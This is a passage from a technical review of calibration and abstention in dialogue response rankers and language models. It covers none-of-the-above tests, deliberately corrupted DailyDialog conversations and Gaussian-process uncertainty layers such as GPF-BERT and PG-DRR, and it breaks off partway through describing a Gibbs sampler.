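Researchers now test whether large language models can detect that no option is correct, usually with exam questions. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on a standard multiple-choice exam in which "None of the above" replaced the correct option. Scores fell by 30 to 50% regardless of model size. DeepSeek-V3 went from 90.8% to 65.7%. The loss was much smaller in mathematics, where a model can work out the answer first and then compare it with the options. Training on examples of the task raised a small Llama model's score from 28.5% to 57.7% on questions where "None of the above" was right.

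Newer models do better, but the problem remains. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct option from 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions, leaving nine candidates as in the early dialogue studies. They told the models to abstain if no option was valid and that a wrong choice would lose them a point. The models still chose an invalid option between 9.9% (Gemini 3.0 Flash) and 52.2% (GPT-4.1 nano) of the time, with GPT-5 at 11.6% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 20.7%. Not knowing the answer explains little of this, because GPT-5 still failed on 10.2% of the questions it had answered correctly in every run before the removal, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.4% of its own. Changing the size of the penalty made almost no difference, but explicitly telling Gemini 3.0 Flash that all options might be wrong cut its failures from about 31% to 9%. On a smaller set of questions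 from many subjects, GPT-5 mini chose an invalid option 46.5% of the time, compared with 14.4% in mathematics.

As with the rankers, the results depend heavily on where the wrong candidates come from. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, a preprint by an independent researcher, Munot (2026) tested three commercial "decision models", which return probabilities over a list of options and write no text. When no option was right and the list had no "none of the above", their average confidence in the chosen option was between 0.49 and 0.87. When "none of the above" was added, they chose it for 93 to 100% of lists filled with random wrong candidates, excluding the many random lists that one model, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, refused to answer. The rate was 79 to 88% when the candidates were the distractors that came with an encyclopedia question, and only 7 to 37% when the models had to recognise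 that a court case involved no violation of the listed articles of the European Convention on Human Rights. Testing only with random candidates would have greatly overstated how well the models detect missing answers.

Chatbot users seldom supply a list of options, and their questions can be unanswerable for many other reasons. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 such questions. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight when its owner asks what dose of medicine to give. A response counted as abstention if it expressed uncertainty, pointed out the problem or declined to give a definite answer. Another language model judged the responses, and its judgements matched human labels 88% of the time on a sample.

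They tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. Most did well on questions with no known answer and poorly or unevenly on the other kinds. Across Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters, size had almost no effect on average. Two models with additional training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science questions. These two models often invented the missing information. A system prompt that described when to abstain improved the results without causing much unnecessary abstention. The models tested are old, so the rates are a poor guide to current chatbots. However, Kim and Jung's results show that accurate recent models still make this kind of error.

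Detecting an unanswerable question may also require a different signal from detecting a wrong answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) distinguishes correct answers, wrong answers to answerable questions, and answers to unanswerable questions, and argues that no single uncertainty score separates all three. If that holds more widely, a system with well-calibrated confidence on answerable questions could still miss the cases that Feng and colleagues had in mind.

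Some models seem to have an internal signal of uncertainty that doesn't affect their replies. Kirichenko and colleagues found that their two reasoning models expressed doubt more often in their reasoning text than in their final answers, which often remained definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem can be solved, but fail to abstain when it can't.

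## Corrupting everyday conversations by degrees: unknown words and missing context (2021)

Penha and Hauff moved a ranker from one collection to another in a single step, so they could not measure how calibration changes as a shift grows. Lee, Park and Choi increased the shift gradually by corrupting ordinary conversations a little more each time.

Lee and colleagues used DailyDialog, a collection of about 13,000 everyday dialogues averaging eight messages each. The dialogues come from websites for people learning English, so they are probably tidier than real chat, but much closer to open-domain conversation than Penha and Hauff's help forums. The ranker was again BERT, fine-tuned to pick the true reply out of ten candidates. They compared its plain softmax confidence with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout and a deep ensemble.

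### Two ways to damage a conversation

The Unknown Word method replaces words in the conversation with synonyms that never occur in the training data. The share of words replaced ranges from 5% to 50% in steps of five percentage points. A separate test keeps the share at 20% and varies which words are replaced, based on their attention weights, which are numbers inside BERT that show how strongly the network draws on each word.

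Insufficient Context deletes whole messages, starting with the earliest. Lee and colleagues applied it to conversations with six messages before the reply and removed up to five. Removing five leaves the ranker with only the most recent message.

Suppose Mia asks Leo what he has bought his sister for her birthday, and Leo says he has found nothing yet. Mia asks what his sister likes, and Leo answers that she drinks a lot of tea. Mia suggests, "You could buy her a nice teapot from the small shop near the station." Leo asks, "How much should I spend?" The ranker has to pick Mia's next message, "Thirty pounds should get you a pretty one", from a list that also contains nine messages from other conversations.

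With six of its fourteen words replaced, Mia's suggestion might become "You could procure her a comely teapot from the diminutive emporium nigh the depot." A person can still follow this, and the right reply is the same. The method depends on this being true in general, but a thesaurus also lists "standing" as a synonym for "station", and a program that picks the wrong sense produces nonsense.

If the experimenter instead deletes the first four messages, the mention of the teapot and the question about money remain, which is enough to recognise the reply. Deleting the fifth message as well leaves only "How much should I spend?" A candidate from another conversation, such as "No more than forty on the shoes", then fits just as well as the true reply, and more training would not help the ranker choose between them.

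### Replacing words

Each cell gives accuracy (R10@1), ECE and Brier score, in that order:

| Words replaced | Plain BERT | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.895 / 0.035 / 0.161 | 0.895 / 0.009 / 0.157 | 0.889 / 0.023 / 0.164 | 0.911 / 0.018 / 0.133 |
| 10% | 0.859 / 0.041 / 0.206 | 0.859 / 0.010 / 0.202 | 0.855 / 0.025 / 0.208 | 0.886 / 0.012 / 0.166 |
| 20% | 0.790 / 0.072 / 0.305 | 0.790 / 0.018 / 0.295 | 0.781 / 0.046 / 0.308 | 0.835 / 0.024 / 0.238 |
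| 30% | 0.688 / 0.115 / 0.450 | 0.688 / 0.039 / 0.429 | 0.671 / 0.089 / 0.456 | 0.740 / 0.051 / 0.362 |
| 40% | 0.544 / 0.198 / 0.647 | 0.544 / 0.111 / 0.605 | 0.528 / 0.169 / 0.648 | 0.605 / 0.112 / 0.542 |
| 50% | 0.441 / 0.259 / 0.796 | 0.441 / 0.156 / 0.737 | 0.424 / 0.233 / 0.798 | 0.487 / 0.183 / 0.699 |

Most of the Brier scores exceed 0.2, the highest possible average over ten candidates, so they must be sums. On this scale, giving every candidate a probability of 10% would score 0.9. The ECE figures are not comparable with Penha and Hauff's, which are much lower. Penha and Hauff calculated theirs over single pairs, half of them true, whereas ECE here appears to compare confidence in the chosen reply with how often that reply is right.

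The plain ranker was probably overconfident in every bin. If so, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which is about 0.93 on intact conversations and 0.70 with half the words replaced. On this estimate, confidence fell by 23 points, only about half as much as it should have, since accuracy fell by 45.

Temperature scaling had the lowest ECE at every level of word replacement, whereas ensembles were better calibrated under strong shift in the image tests of Ovadia and colleagues. But a temperature fitted on intact conversations helped less as more words were replaced. It removed three quarters of the plain ranker's calibration error at 20% replacement and two fifths at 50%.

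The ensemble was more accurate than the single rankers and had the best Brier score at every replacement level. Its accuracy lead over plain BERT grew from 1.6 points on intact conversations to 6.1 points at 40% replacement. An operator who only wants a well-calibrated confidence score for each reply would choose temperature scaling here, while one who wants better replies would choose the ensemble. The obvious next step is to apply temperature scaling to the ensemble, which none of the four methods did.

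Dropout helped little. It reduced ECE by a third on intact conversations but by only a tenth at 50% replacement, and accuracy was slightly lower at nearly every level.

To test word importance, Lee and colleagues sorted each conversation's words by attention weight, divided them into five equal groups, and replaced one group at a time, or about seven words per conversation. Replacing the group with the lowest weights left the plain ranker's accuracy at 0.870, and the next three groups gave 0.868, 0.867 and 0.858. Only the top group made a clear difference, lowering accuracy to 0.803 and raising ECE to 0.067, compared with 0.039 to 0.047 for the others. Temperature scaling kept ECE between 0.012 and 0.015 for all five groups, so the ranker's confidence stayed close to its accuracy at this mild level of damage.

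Replacing a random fifth of the words should give an accuracy between these extremes. In the main test, however, accuracy at 20% replacement was 0.790, slightly below the result for replacing the most heavily weighted words. Either the main test also tended to replace heavily weighted words, or the two tests differed in some other way, such as the number of words replaced in each conversation.

### Deleting messages

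Missing messages did less harm than replaced words:

| Messages deleted | Plain BERT | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 6 | 0.893 / 0.033 / 0.159 | 0.893 / 0.014 / 0.155 | 0.886 / 0.025 / 0.163 | 0.908 / 0.015 / 0.134 |
| 2 of 6 | 0.873 / 0.047 / 0.190 | 0.873 / 0.017 / 0.184 | 0.867 / 0.033 / 0.191 | 0.886 / 0.025 / 0.162 |
| 3 of 6 | 0.852 / 0.057 / 0.219 | 0.852 / 0.026 / 0.212 | 0.846 / 0.042 / 0.221 | 0.873 / 0.033 / 0.186 |
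| 4 of 6 | 0.825 / 0.063 / 0.251 | 0.825 / 0.024 / 0.243 | 0.824 / 0.045 / 0.253 | 0.850 / 0.035 / 0.218 |
| 5 of 6 | 0.742 / 0.093 / 0.368 | 0.742 / 0.031 / 0.351 | 0.738 / 0.074 / 0.366 | 0.762 / 0.056 / 0.323 |

The first four deletions lowered the plain ranker's accuracy by a total of 6.8 points, and the fifth lowered it by another 8.3. As in the teapot conversation, the last two messages usually contain most of the information the ranker needs. The order of the methods was the same as before. Temperature scaling had the best calibration once any messages were missing, and the ensemble had the best accuracy and Brier score.

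Deleting five messages and replacing a quarter of the words lower accuracy to almost the same level (0.742 and 0.738). The plain ranker's ECE is also almost the same in both cases (0.093 and 0.095), as is the ECE after temperature scaling (0.031 and 0.029). The type of corruption seems to matter little for calibration, and the number of additional errors predicts the calibration error quite well on its own.

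### Unfamiliar words or lost meaning

The name Unknown Word implies that unfamiliarity does the damage. To check this, Lee and colleagues ran the same test with known words, meaning words that occur more than 5,000 times in the training data:

| With half the words replaced | Plain BERT | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By unknown words | 0.441 / 0.259 | 0.441 / 0.156 | 0.424 / 0.233 | 0.487 / 0.183 |
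| By known words | 0.505 / 0.213 | 0.505 / 0.114 | 0.491 / 0.190 | 0.558 / 0.140 |

These cells give accuracy and ECE. For plain BERT, substituting known words caused 86% of the loss of accuracy and 79% of the rise in ECE, so most of the damage comes from losing the original words and their meaning. The exact split between lost meaning and unfamiliarity is uncertain. DailyDialog has only about 100,000 messages, so few words except the most common can reach 5,000 occurrences, and those are unlikely to include a close substitute for "teapot". If the rare synonyms preserved more of the meaning than these common words did, unfamiliarity caused more than the remaining 14% of the accuracy loss and 21% of the ECE rise.

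In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) examined four programs that try to fool BERT classifiers by replacing words with supposed synonyms. From human ratings and a probabilistic analysis, they estimated that 96 to 99% of the resulting texts no longer meant the same as the originals. These programs search for the most harmful substitutions. Lee and colleagues' replacements did not depend on the ranker's answer, so the rate for them is probably lower.

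In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), a language model marked students' answers, and replacing words with synonyms reduced the reliability of the marks more than typing or scanning errors did. The model sometimes marked an answer wrong because a synonym had changed the answer's meaning or broken its grammar, and in those cases the lower mark may be correct.

Likewise, nobody could expect the ranker to keep finding the true reply if half the words no longer mean what they did. The problem is that its confidence fell too little.

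The other control was for length, because deleting five messages leaves a very short conversation, and short inputs might be a problem in themselves. Lee and colleagues tested conversations that naturally had between one and six messages before the reply. Across these lengths, the plain ranker's accuracy stayed between 0.884 and 0.908, with no steady trend, and its ECE stayed between 0.028 and 0.046. Accuracy was 0.886 for conversations that naturally had one message, compared with 0.742 for those in which deletion had left only one.

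A short conversation is therefore harmless in itself. When a conversation has only one message so far, the next message can only respond to that one, whereas the seventh message of a longer conversation often refers back to earlier ones. The two tests thus differ in the kind of reply the ranker must find as well as in the text available to it, but the same difference arises in practice when a system's software cuts off the start of a long chat.

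### Weak points in the design

"Unknown" words are those absent from the fine-tuning data. BERT's pretraining had already included a large amount of general text, where words like "emporium" and "depot" are not unusual. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about words new to the whole model, such as slang coined after its training or the name of a new medicine.

The set of conversations also changes with the level of damage. The intact test set has 6,639 conversations and the word-importance test has 5,925, presumably because some conversations have too few words with a suitable synonym. This change in the sample could explain some of the differences between levels. A fall from 0.895 to 0.441 is far too large for that to be the main cause, but small differences between neighbouring levels are less reliable. Testing the same conversations at every level would have avoided the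 problem.

Lee and colleagues ran the test on one dataset and reported no error bars. With 6,639 conversations, sampling error alone is about 0.7 percentage points either way for an accuracy near 0.9, and variation between training runs adds to that. The ensemble's lead on heavily damaged conversations is probably real, but the gap between dropout and plain BERT often isn't worth interpreting. Small ECE values are also unstable. After temperature scaling, ECE was higher on intact six-message conversations (0.036) than on conversations that had lost five of their six messages (0.031).

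Lee and colleagues also computed the variances from dropout and the ensemble but never evaluated them. Disagreement between ensemble members should rise when words are unfamiliar, but not necessarily when a clear but incomplete conversation fits several replies. The two corruptions would have been a good test of whether the variance distinguishes these cases. They also reported no AUROC or rejection curve, so we don't know whether low confidence still picked out the wrong replies in corrupted conversations.

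The paper also makes a smaller mistake in describing Insufficient Context. Its example of 20% deletion removes two of five messages, which is 40%. The results measure deletion in sixths of a six-message conversation, so the mistake probably affects only the example.

In *An Empirical Study on the Overlapping Problem of Open-Domain Dialogue Datasets*, Wen, Luo and Mou (2022) found a more serious flaw in DailyDialog itself, where 23.15% of test items, each a context with its reply, also occur word for word in the training set. The likely cause is that different language-learning websites carry the same material. A small text generator they trained on DailyDialog scored about 34 on BLEU-2, a measure of word overlap with the true reply, but only about 8 after they removed duplicates and near-duplicates from the test set.

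The standard test set has 6,740 items, so Lee and colleagues' 6,639 probably come from it and include many of these copies. Even if 23% of the items were copies and the ranker got all of them right, its accuracy on the rest would still be about 0.86, compared with 0.895 overall. The effect on calibration is harder to judge. If the validation set also contains copies, a temperature fitted on it is too low for new conversations.

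### How much of the history dialogue models use

A model can only be affected by damage to a conversation if it uses the damaged part. In *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) tested whether models that generate replies use the conversation history. They trained small recurrent networks and transformers on intact conversations from four collections, including DailyDialog, and altered the history in ten ways at test time.

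They measured perplexity, which expresses how poorly a model predicts the words of the true reply. It is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. These are some of the increases on DailyDialog, averaged over five training runs:

| Change to the history | Recurrent network with attention (29.65 when intact) | Transformer (28.73 when intact) |
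|---|---|---|
| First message dropped | +0.32 | +0.27 |
| Last message dropped | +4.84 | +2.43 |
| All but the last message dropped | +4.76 | +3.28 |
| 30% of words dropped at random | +2.03 | +1.20 |
| All nouns dropped | +2.22 | +2.60 |
| Words shuffled within each message | +2.82 | +0.15 |

The transformer predicted the reply almost as well when the words of every message were shuffled. Sankar and colleagues concluded that these models use far less of the conversation history than they receive.

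Their results agree with those for Insufficient Context that the first message hardly matters and recent ones matter a great deal. The two studies' results for words look quite different. Removing 30% of the words raised the transformer's perplexity by only 4%, whereas replacing 30% lowered the BERT ranker's accuracy by 21 points. Part of the reason may be that a wrong word misleads more than a missing one. BERT was also much larger and pretrained. The measures differ too. Perplexity averages over every word of a reply, including many that are easy to predict from grammar alone, while choosing among ten candidates depends almost entirely on how they relate to the conversation.

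Other dialogue researchers soon used these alterations for purposes other than studying confidence. *Which Kind Is Better in Open-domain Multi-turn Dialog, Hierarchical or Non-hierarchical Models?* (2020) uses several of them to compare how well different architectures use the history, and *Learning from Perturbations* (2021) uses altered histories in a training method.

No one seems to have replicated Unknown Word and Insufficient Context. *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation with Gaussian Process for Reliable Dialog Response Retrieval* (2023), a study of calibration in reply ranking, returned to training on one collection and testing on another.

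### Similar damage to the inputs of language models

Large language models can also often answer well without most of the conversation history. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.2, answer each user message from real chats with language models, using different amounts of history. GPT-5 judged the answers against those written with the full history. Keeping only the last exchange often gave comparable quality, but deleting everything before the current message made answers substantially worse. Similarly, the BERT ranker's accuracy fell modestly when three messages remained and by a large amount when only the last did.

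Huang and colleagues estimate that 36.4% of user messages in the middle of a chat make sense on their own. A model's confidence need not fall when the history before these messages is removed. Sometimes it should rise, because a model may repeat mistakes from earlier replies it can still see. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports 34 cases in which models solved a task only without their earlier replies, and five in which they solved it only with them. A confidence score that dropped with every deleted message would therefore be wrong for many real chats.

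Misspellings are a more natural way to corrupt words than rare synonyms, and some recent studies add them in increasing amounts. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses typing errors and filler words at four rates, from 5 to 30% of the words in a prompt. *Noise-Response Calibration* (2026) raises the rate of missing and misspelt words to check whether a language model gets worse at labelling texts, as it should.

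Lee and colleagues did not measure how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but *Unsure but Certain* (2026) reports this measure for misspelled school mathematics problems. The model tested was LLaDA, which fills in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. The AUROC of its confidence was 0.666 on clean problems, 0.633 with misspellings that people really make, and 0.575 with randomly swapped characters. The random swaps damaged the problems far more because they could also affect the numbers, and accuracy was 0.37, compared with 0.765 under the real misspellings. Confidence thus became a poorer guide to which answers were right as the damage grew. These results cover one model on one kind of task, and its confidence was a weak guide even on clean text.

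van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, carried out a close counterpart of Insufficient Context. He gave gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, questions about encyclopedia paragraphs and cut each paragraph from the end, down to nothing in the last of five steps. At each step the model answered ten times. Confidence was the share of the ten that gave the most common answer, and van Buuren compared it with the entropy of the answers.

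Accuracy fell much faster than confidence. Among the 148 questions that depended most on the paragraph, accuracy without it was 0.05 while confidence was 0.52. Entropy rose as the text was removed and predicted accuracy somewhat better than confidence did. With half the paragraph left, entropy explained 24% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 19% for confidence. Van Buuren therefore recommends entropy, but the advantage is small. He also selected the 148 questions partly because their answers varied without the paragraph, which favours entropy in that group.

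Neither confidence nor entropy can catch an error that the model repeats every time. When gpt-4o-mini was asked what AFC stands for without being shown the paragraph, it kept answering "Asian Football Confederation", although the question was about American football. Confidence was 1 and entropy was 0. The same thing happened with about a tenth of the 400 questions in the full sample.

Calibration can also look good on average while confidence ignores the missing text altogether. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, put this into a formula. Take one question with two sets of evidence, and let $\bar{c}$ and $\bar{p}$ be the average confidence and the average rate of correct answers over the two. Let $\delta$ be the change in confidence from one set to the other minus the change in the success rate. Then

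$$\text{mean squared error} = (\bar{c} - \bar{p})^2 + \frac{\delta^2}{4}.$$

Suppose a model always reports 0.7, like the earlier model that talked about cooking and law, but succeeds 90% of the time with the full evidence and 50% with half of it. The first term is zero but the second is 0.04, and only confidence that changes with the evidence can remove the second term.

To measure this, Li and colleagues showed models the same question with different selections of evidence and had them answer repeatedly to find the success rate for each. One of their three datasets has questions that require three paragraphs of an encyclopedia. They replaced missing paragraphs with related but useless ones, so that the length of the text gave nothing away. Confidence was the probability that the model chose to answer instead of asking for more information. They compared the untrained model with Platt scaling,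 a relative of temperature scaling that fits two numbers instead of one, and with a version that they trained to predict its own success rate across the different selections. The last number in each cell is the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success:

| Brier / AUROC / correlation of changes | Kimi K2.6 | Qwen, 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.184 / 0.750 / 0.430 | 0.182 / 0.738 / 0.274 |
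| Platt scaling | 0.142 / 0.750 / 0.431 | 0.123 / 0.738 / 0.423 |
| Trained on varied evidence | 0.134 / 0.787 / 0.632 | 0.092 / 0.830 / 0.717 |

Rescaling produced much of the improvement in the Brier score but left AUROC unchanged. Training on varied evidence raised AUROC as well. A version that Li and colleagues trained only on complete evidence did worse on every measure.

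## Gaussian process layers as a cheaper estimate of uncertainty (2023)

Dropout and ensembles multiply the computation needed for every reply, and they did little to reduce calibration error when Penha and Hauff applied their rankers to another domain. In two papers from 2023, Tong Ye of Ping An Technology and colleagues tried to get a better estimate from a single model by replacing BERT's output layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation with Gaussian Process for Reliable Dialog Response Retrieval* describes a ranker called GPF-BERT. *On the Calibration and Uncertainty with Pólya-Gamma Augmentation for Dialog Retrieval Models* (Ye, Si and colleagues, 2023) describes a related ranker called PG-DRR.

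### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that networks with ReLU units almost always become highly confident far from their training data. These units, which many networks use, pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. As an input moves away from the training data in a straight line, each unit eventually stays on or stays off. From then on the whole network is a single linear function, as *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) explains, so the differences between its raw scores usually keep growing with distance. If the difference between two classes' scores grows by 2 per unit of distance, the softmax gives a confidence of 88% at distance 1, 98%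 at distance 2 and 99.995% at distance 5.

The result doesn't apply directly to BERT, which uses a smoother unit than ReLU and rescales its hidden vectors at every layer, so no conversation can be arbitrarily far from the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that a limited range of inputs likewise rules out arbitrarily high confidence. But BERT's ordinary output layer only multiplies the final vector by learned weights, so a vector far out on the "relevant" side gets a high score even if no training conversation was near it.

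A Gaussian process compares the new vector $h$ with the training vectors. It measures their similarity with a kernel, often the radial basis function

$$k(h,h') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h-h'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

which equals $s^2$ for identical vectors and falls towards zero as they move apart. The length $\ell$ sets how quickly it falls. The prediction is an average score $m$ with a variance $v$, which a standard approximation turns into a probability:

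$$p \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}.$$

Take a process with $s=\ell=1$ and a single training example, whose score was 4 with a noise variance of 0.1:

| Distance from the example | Similarity | Average score | Variance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.64 | 0.09 | 97% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 2.21 | 0.67 | 88% |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 51% |

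Dividing by the square root works like temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each input. Unlike a single temperature, it can change which replies have the highest confidence. In this example, the temperature never exceeds 1.18, and most of the fall in confidence comes from the average score returning to zero, its value before training.

### How GPF-BERT works

GPF-BERT builds on SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process), which Google researchers introduced in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020). The Gaussian process works on the vector of 768 numbers that BERT produces for each conversation and candidate, so the distances between vectors must reflect how different the inputs are. If BERT maps an unfamiliar conversation to the same vector as a familiar one, a fault known as feature collapse, the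 Gaussian process cannot tell them apart.

Spectral normalisation is meant to prevent this. The spectral norm $\lVert W\rVert_2$ of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. After each training step, the program estimates this norm and shrinks the matrix if it exceeds a limit $c$:

$$W \leftarrow \frac{c\,W}{\lVert W\rVert_2} \quad \text{if } \lVert W\rVert_2 > c.$$

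This helps because each block of the network adds its output to its input. If the added part can differ between two inputs by at most 0.9 times their distance, then inputs 10 apart end up between 1 and 19 apart, so the block can't make them identical or move them arbitrarily far apart. This isn't strictly guaranteed in BERT, because attention multiplies parts of the input with one another and a limit on the weights doesn't fully control the result. Preserving distance also doesn't make it meaningful. *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2021) points out that distance between raw inputs may reflect little of their meaning, although training encourages the network to find features in which distance reflects more of it.

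The next difficulty is size. An exact Gaussian process needs the similarity of every training pair to every other, which for MSDialog's 246,000 pairs means a table of about 60 billion numbers. GPF-BERT avoids the table with random Fourier features. It turns each vector into $L$ cosine waves,

$$\Phi(h) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{L}}\cos(-Wh+b),$$

with random numbers in $W$ and $b$ that stay fixed during training. (This $W$ is separate from BERT's own weight matrices.) Multiplying the features of two inputs together and adding up the products gives approximately their kernel similarity. The score is then $\Phi(h)^\top\beta$, a weighted sum whose weights $\beta$ the network learns in the usual way. This leaves a table of $L$ by $L$ numbers, however large the collection.

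For the variance, GPF-BERT uses a Laplace approximation, which replaces the true distribution over $\beta$ with a bell curve around the best-fitting weights:

$$\hat\Sigma^{-1} = I + \sum_i \hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\,\Phi_i\Phi_i^\top, \qquad v(h) = \Phi(h)^\top\hat\Sigma\,\Phi(h).$$

Each training pair adds evidence in the direction of its features, and it adds the most when the ranker's probability $\hat p_i$ for it is near one half. Suppose a new pair has a feature vector of length one, and a hundred training pairs with a probability of 0.8 have the same features. Each contributes 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, for a total of 16, so the variance is 1/(1 + 16), or about 0.06. If no training pair has features in common with the new one, the variance is 1.

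In practice the program updates this matrix with every batch of 16 pairs:

$$\hat\Sigma_t^{-1} = \alpha\hat\Sigma_{t-1}^{-1} + (1-\alpha)\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{batch}}\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\Phi_i\Phi_i^\top.$$

The paper describes $\alpha$ as small, which must be a mistake. A small $\alpha$ would make the estimate depend almost entirely on the last 16 pairs, so $\alpha$ is presumably close to 1.

The F in GPF-BERT stands for focal loss, a change to the training objective that has nothing to do with distance. Ordinary cross-entropy loss is $-\log \hat p$, where $\hat p$ is now the probability of the correct label. Focal loss is

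$$L_{\text{focal}} = -(1-\hat p)^\gamma\log\hat p.$$

With $\gamma=2$, an example with a probability of 0.9 keeps only 1% of its loss (0.001 instead of 0.105), while one at 0.3 keeps 49% (0.59 instead of 1.20). Training therefore pushes easy examples from 0.9 towards 1 much less strongly, and Guo and colleagues blamed that push for overconfidence. The paper also cites the bound $L_{\text{focal}} \ge L_{\text{cross-entropy}} - \gamma H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the prediction, so lowering the focal loss tends to keep entropy high on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

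### Results on foreign collections

GPF-BERT was better calibrated than plain BERT on in-distribution data, with similar or slightly better accuracy. It reduced ECE from 0.125 to 0.025 on MSDialog, from 0.169 to 0.025 on MANtIS and from 0.037 to 0.016 on the Ubuntu chat.

The cross-domain results are averages over five runs. The first and last columns of figures give R10@1 and then ECE, and the others give ECE alone:

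| Trained on → tested on | BERT | Dropout | "Ensemble" | SNGP | GPF-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSDialog → MANtIS | 0.378 / 0.343 | 0.328 | 0.331 | 0.307 | 0.381 / 0.206 |
| MSDialog → Ubuntu | 0.609 / 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.097 | 0.085 | 0.612 / 0.026 |
| MANtIS → MSDialog | 0.430 / 0.514 | 0.497 | 0.503 | 0.485 | 0.452 / 0.364 |
| MANtIS → Ubuntu | 0.662 / 0.071 | 0.061 | 0.064 | 0.059 | 0.659 / 0.025 |
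| Ubuntu → MSDialog | 0.324 / 0.616 | 0.622 | 0.610 | 0.607 | 0.431 / 0.528 |
| Ubuntu → MANtIS | 0.250 / 0.510 | 0.537 | 0.508 | 0.494 | 0.283 / 0.400 |

GPF-BERT has the lowest ECE in every row, but in four of the six it is still at least 0.2. For the ranker moved from Ubuntu to MSDialog, it only lowers ECE from 0.616 to 0.528. If these figures compare the confidence in the chosen reply with how often that reply is right, GPF-BERT was about 96% confident there and right 43% of the time, which makes its confidence too unreliable to show users.

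The Gaussian process alone contributed little of the improvement. Averaged over the six transfers, ECE fell from 0.361 with plain BERT to 0.340 with SNGP and 0.258 with GPF-BERT, so SNGP, which lacks focal loss, achieved only a fifth of the reduction. In an ablation on MSDialog and its two transfers, BERT with focal loss and no Gaussian process chose replies more accurately than GPF-BERT but was worse calibrated. The two parts together seem to improve calibration more than either does alone.

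SNGP's weak effect in the dialogue test is surprising given its reputation. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), an overview of the field, counts it among the strongest single-model methods and reports that it matches deep ensembles. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) also confirmed on a small artificial problem that its variance grows with distance from the training data. One possible explanation is that the foreign conversations were not far from the training data in BERT's hidden space, because requests for computer help resemble one another. Another is that the random features made the variance too small. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) describes this problem, called variance starvation, in which a fixed set of features systematically underestimates variance away from the data. The dialogue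 papers report accuracy and ECE but not the variances, so they don't show whether uncertainty rose on the foreign collections at all.

### Running time and the weak ensemble

GPF-BERT's clear advantage is speed. These are the times for the MSDialog test:

| | BERT | Dropout, ten passes | "Ensemble" | GPF-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 6.8 | 65.0 | 71.8 | 7.9 |
| Size as printed | 413 | 413 | 827 | 454 |

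The paper gives the sizes in millions of parameters, but the figures are almost certainly megabytes. A BERT of this kind has about 108 million parameters, which take up 413 megabytes.

The "ensemble" combines the predictions of a plain BERT and a dropout BERT, so it is not a deep ensemble in the usual sense. The paper's description is garbled, but the table supports this reading. The ensemble's time is exactly the sum of the times for BERT and dropout, and its size is exactly that of two BERTs. In seven of the nine tests, its ECE falls between those of its two members. The comparison is therefore almost no evidence of how well five or ten independently trained rankers would have done. Multiplying the time for one plain BERT by five gives about 34 minutes for an ensemble of five.

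Neither paper includes temperature scaling, which had the best calibration in nearly all of Lee and colleagues' tests. It would have been the natural comparison for focal loss, since it also lowers confidence everywhere.

### PG-DRR and its sampler

PG-DRR uses the radial basis function kernel directly, without random features, and replaces the Laplace approximation with sampling. The difficulty both methods address is that a Gaussian process works with bell curves, while the labels are only "relevant" or "not relevant". Combining a bell curve with the probability of such a label gives a distribution with no simple formula. Gundersen (2019), in *Pólya-Gamma Augmentation*, explains a way round this that Nicholas Polson and coauthors published in 2013. For a score $g$ and a label $y$ of 0 or 1,

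$$\frac{e^{yg}}{1+e^{g}} = \frac12\,e^{(y-1/2)g}\int_0^\infty e^{-wg^2/2}\,p(w)\,dw,$$

where $w$ is an extra random number from the Pólya-Gamma distribution. The identity is exact, and once $w$ has a fixed value, the right-hand side has the shape of a bell curve in $g$. The combination with the Gaussian process is then another bell curve.

Nobody knows the right $w$, so PG-DRR finds plausible values by Gibbs sampling:

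1. Draw starting scores $g$ from the Gaussian process and starting values of $w$.
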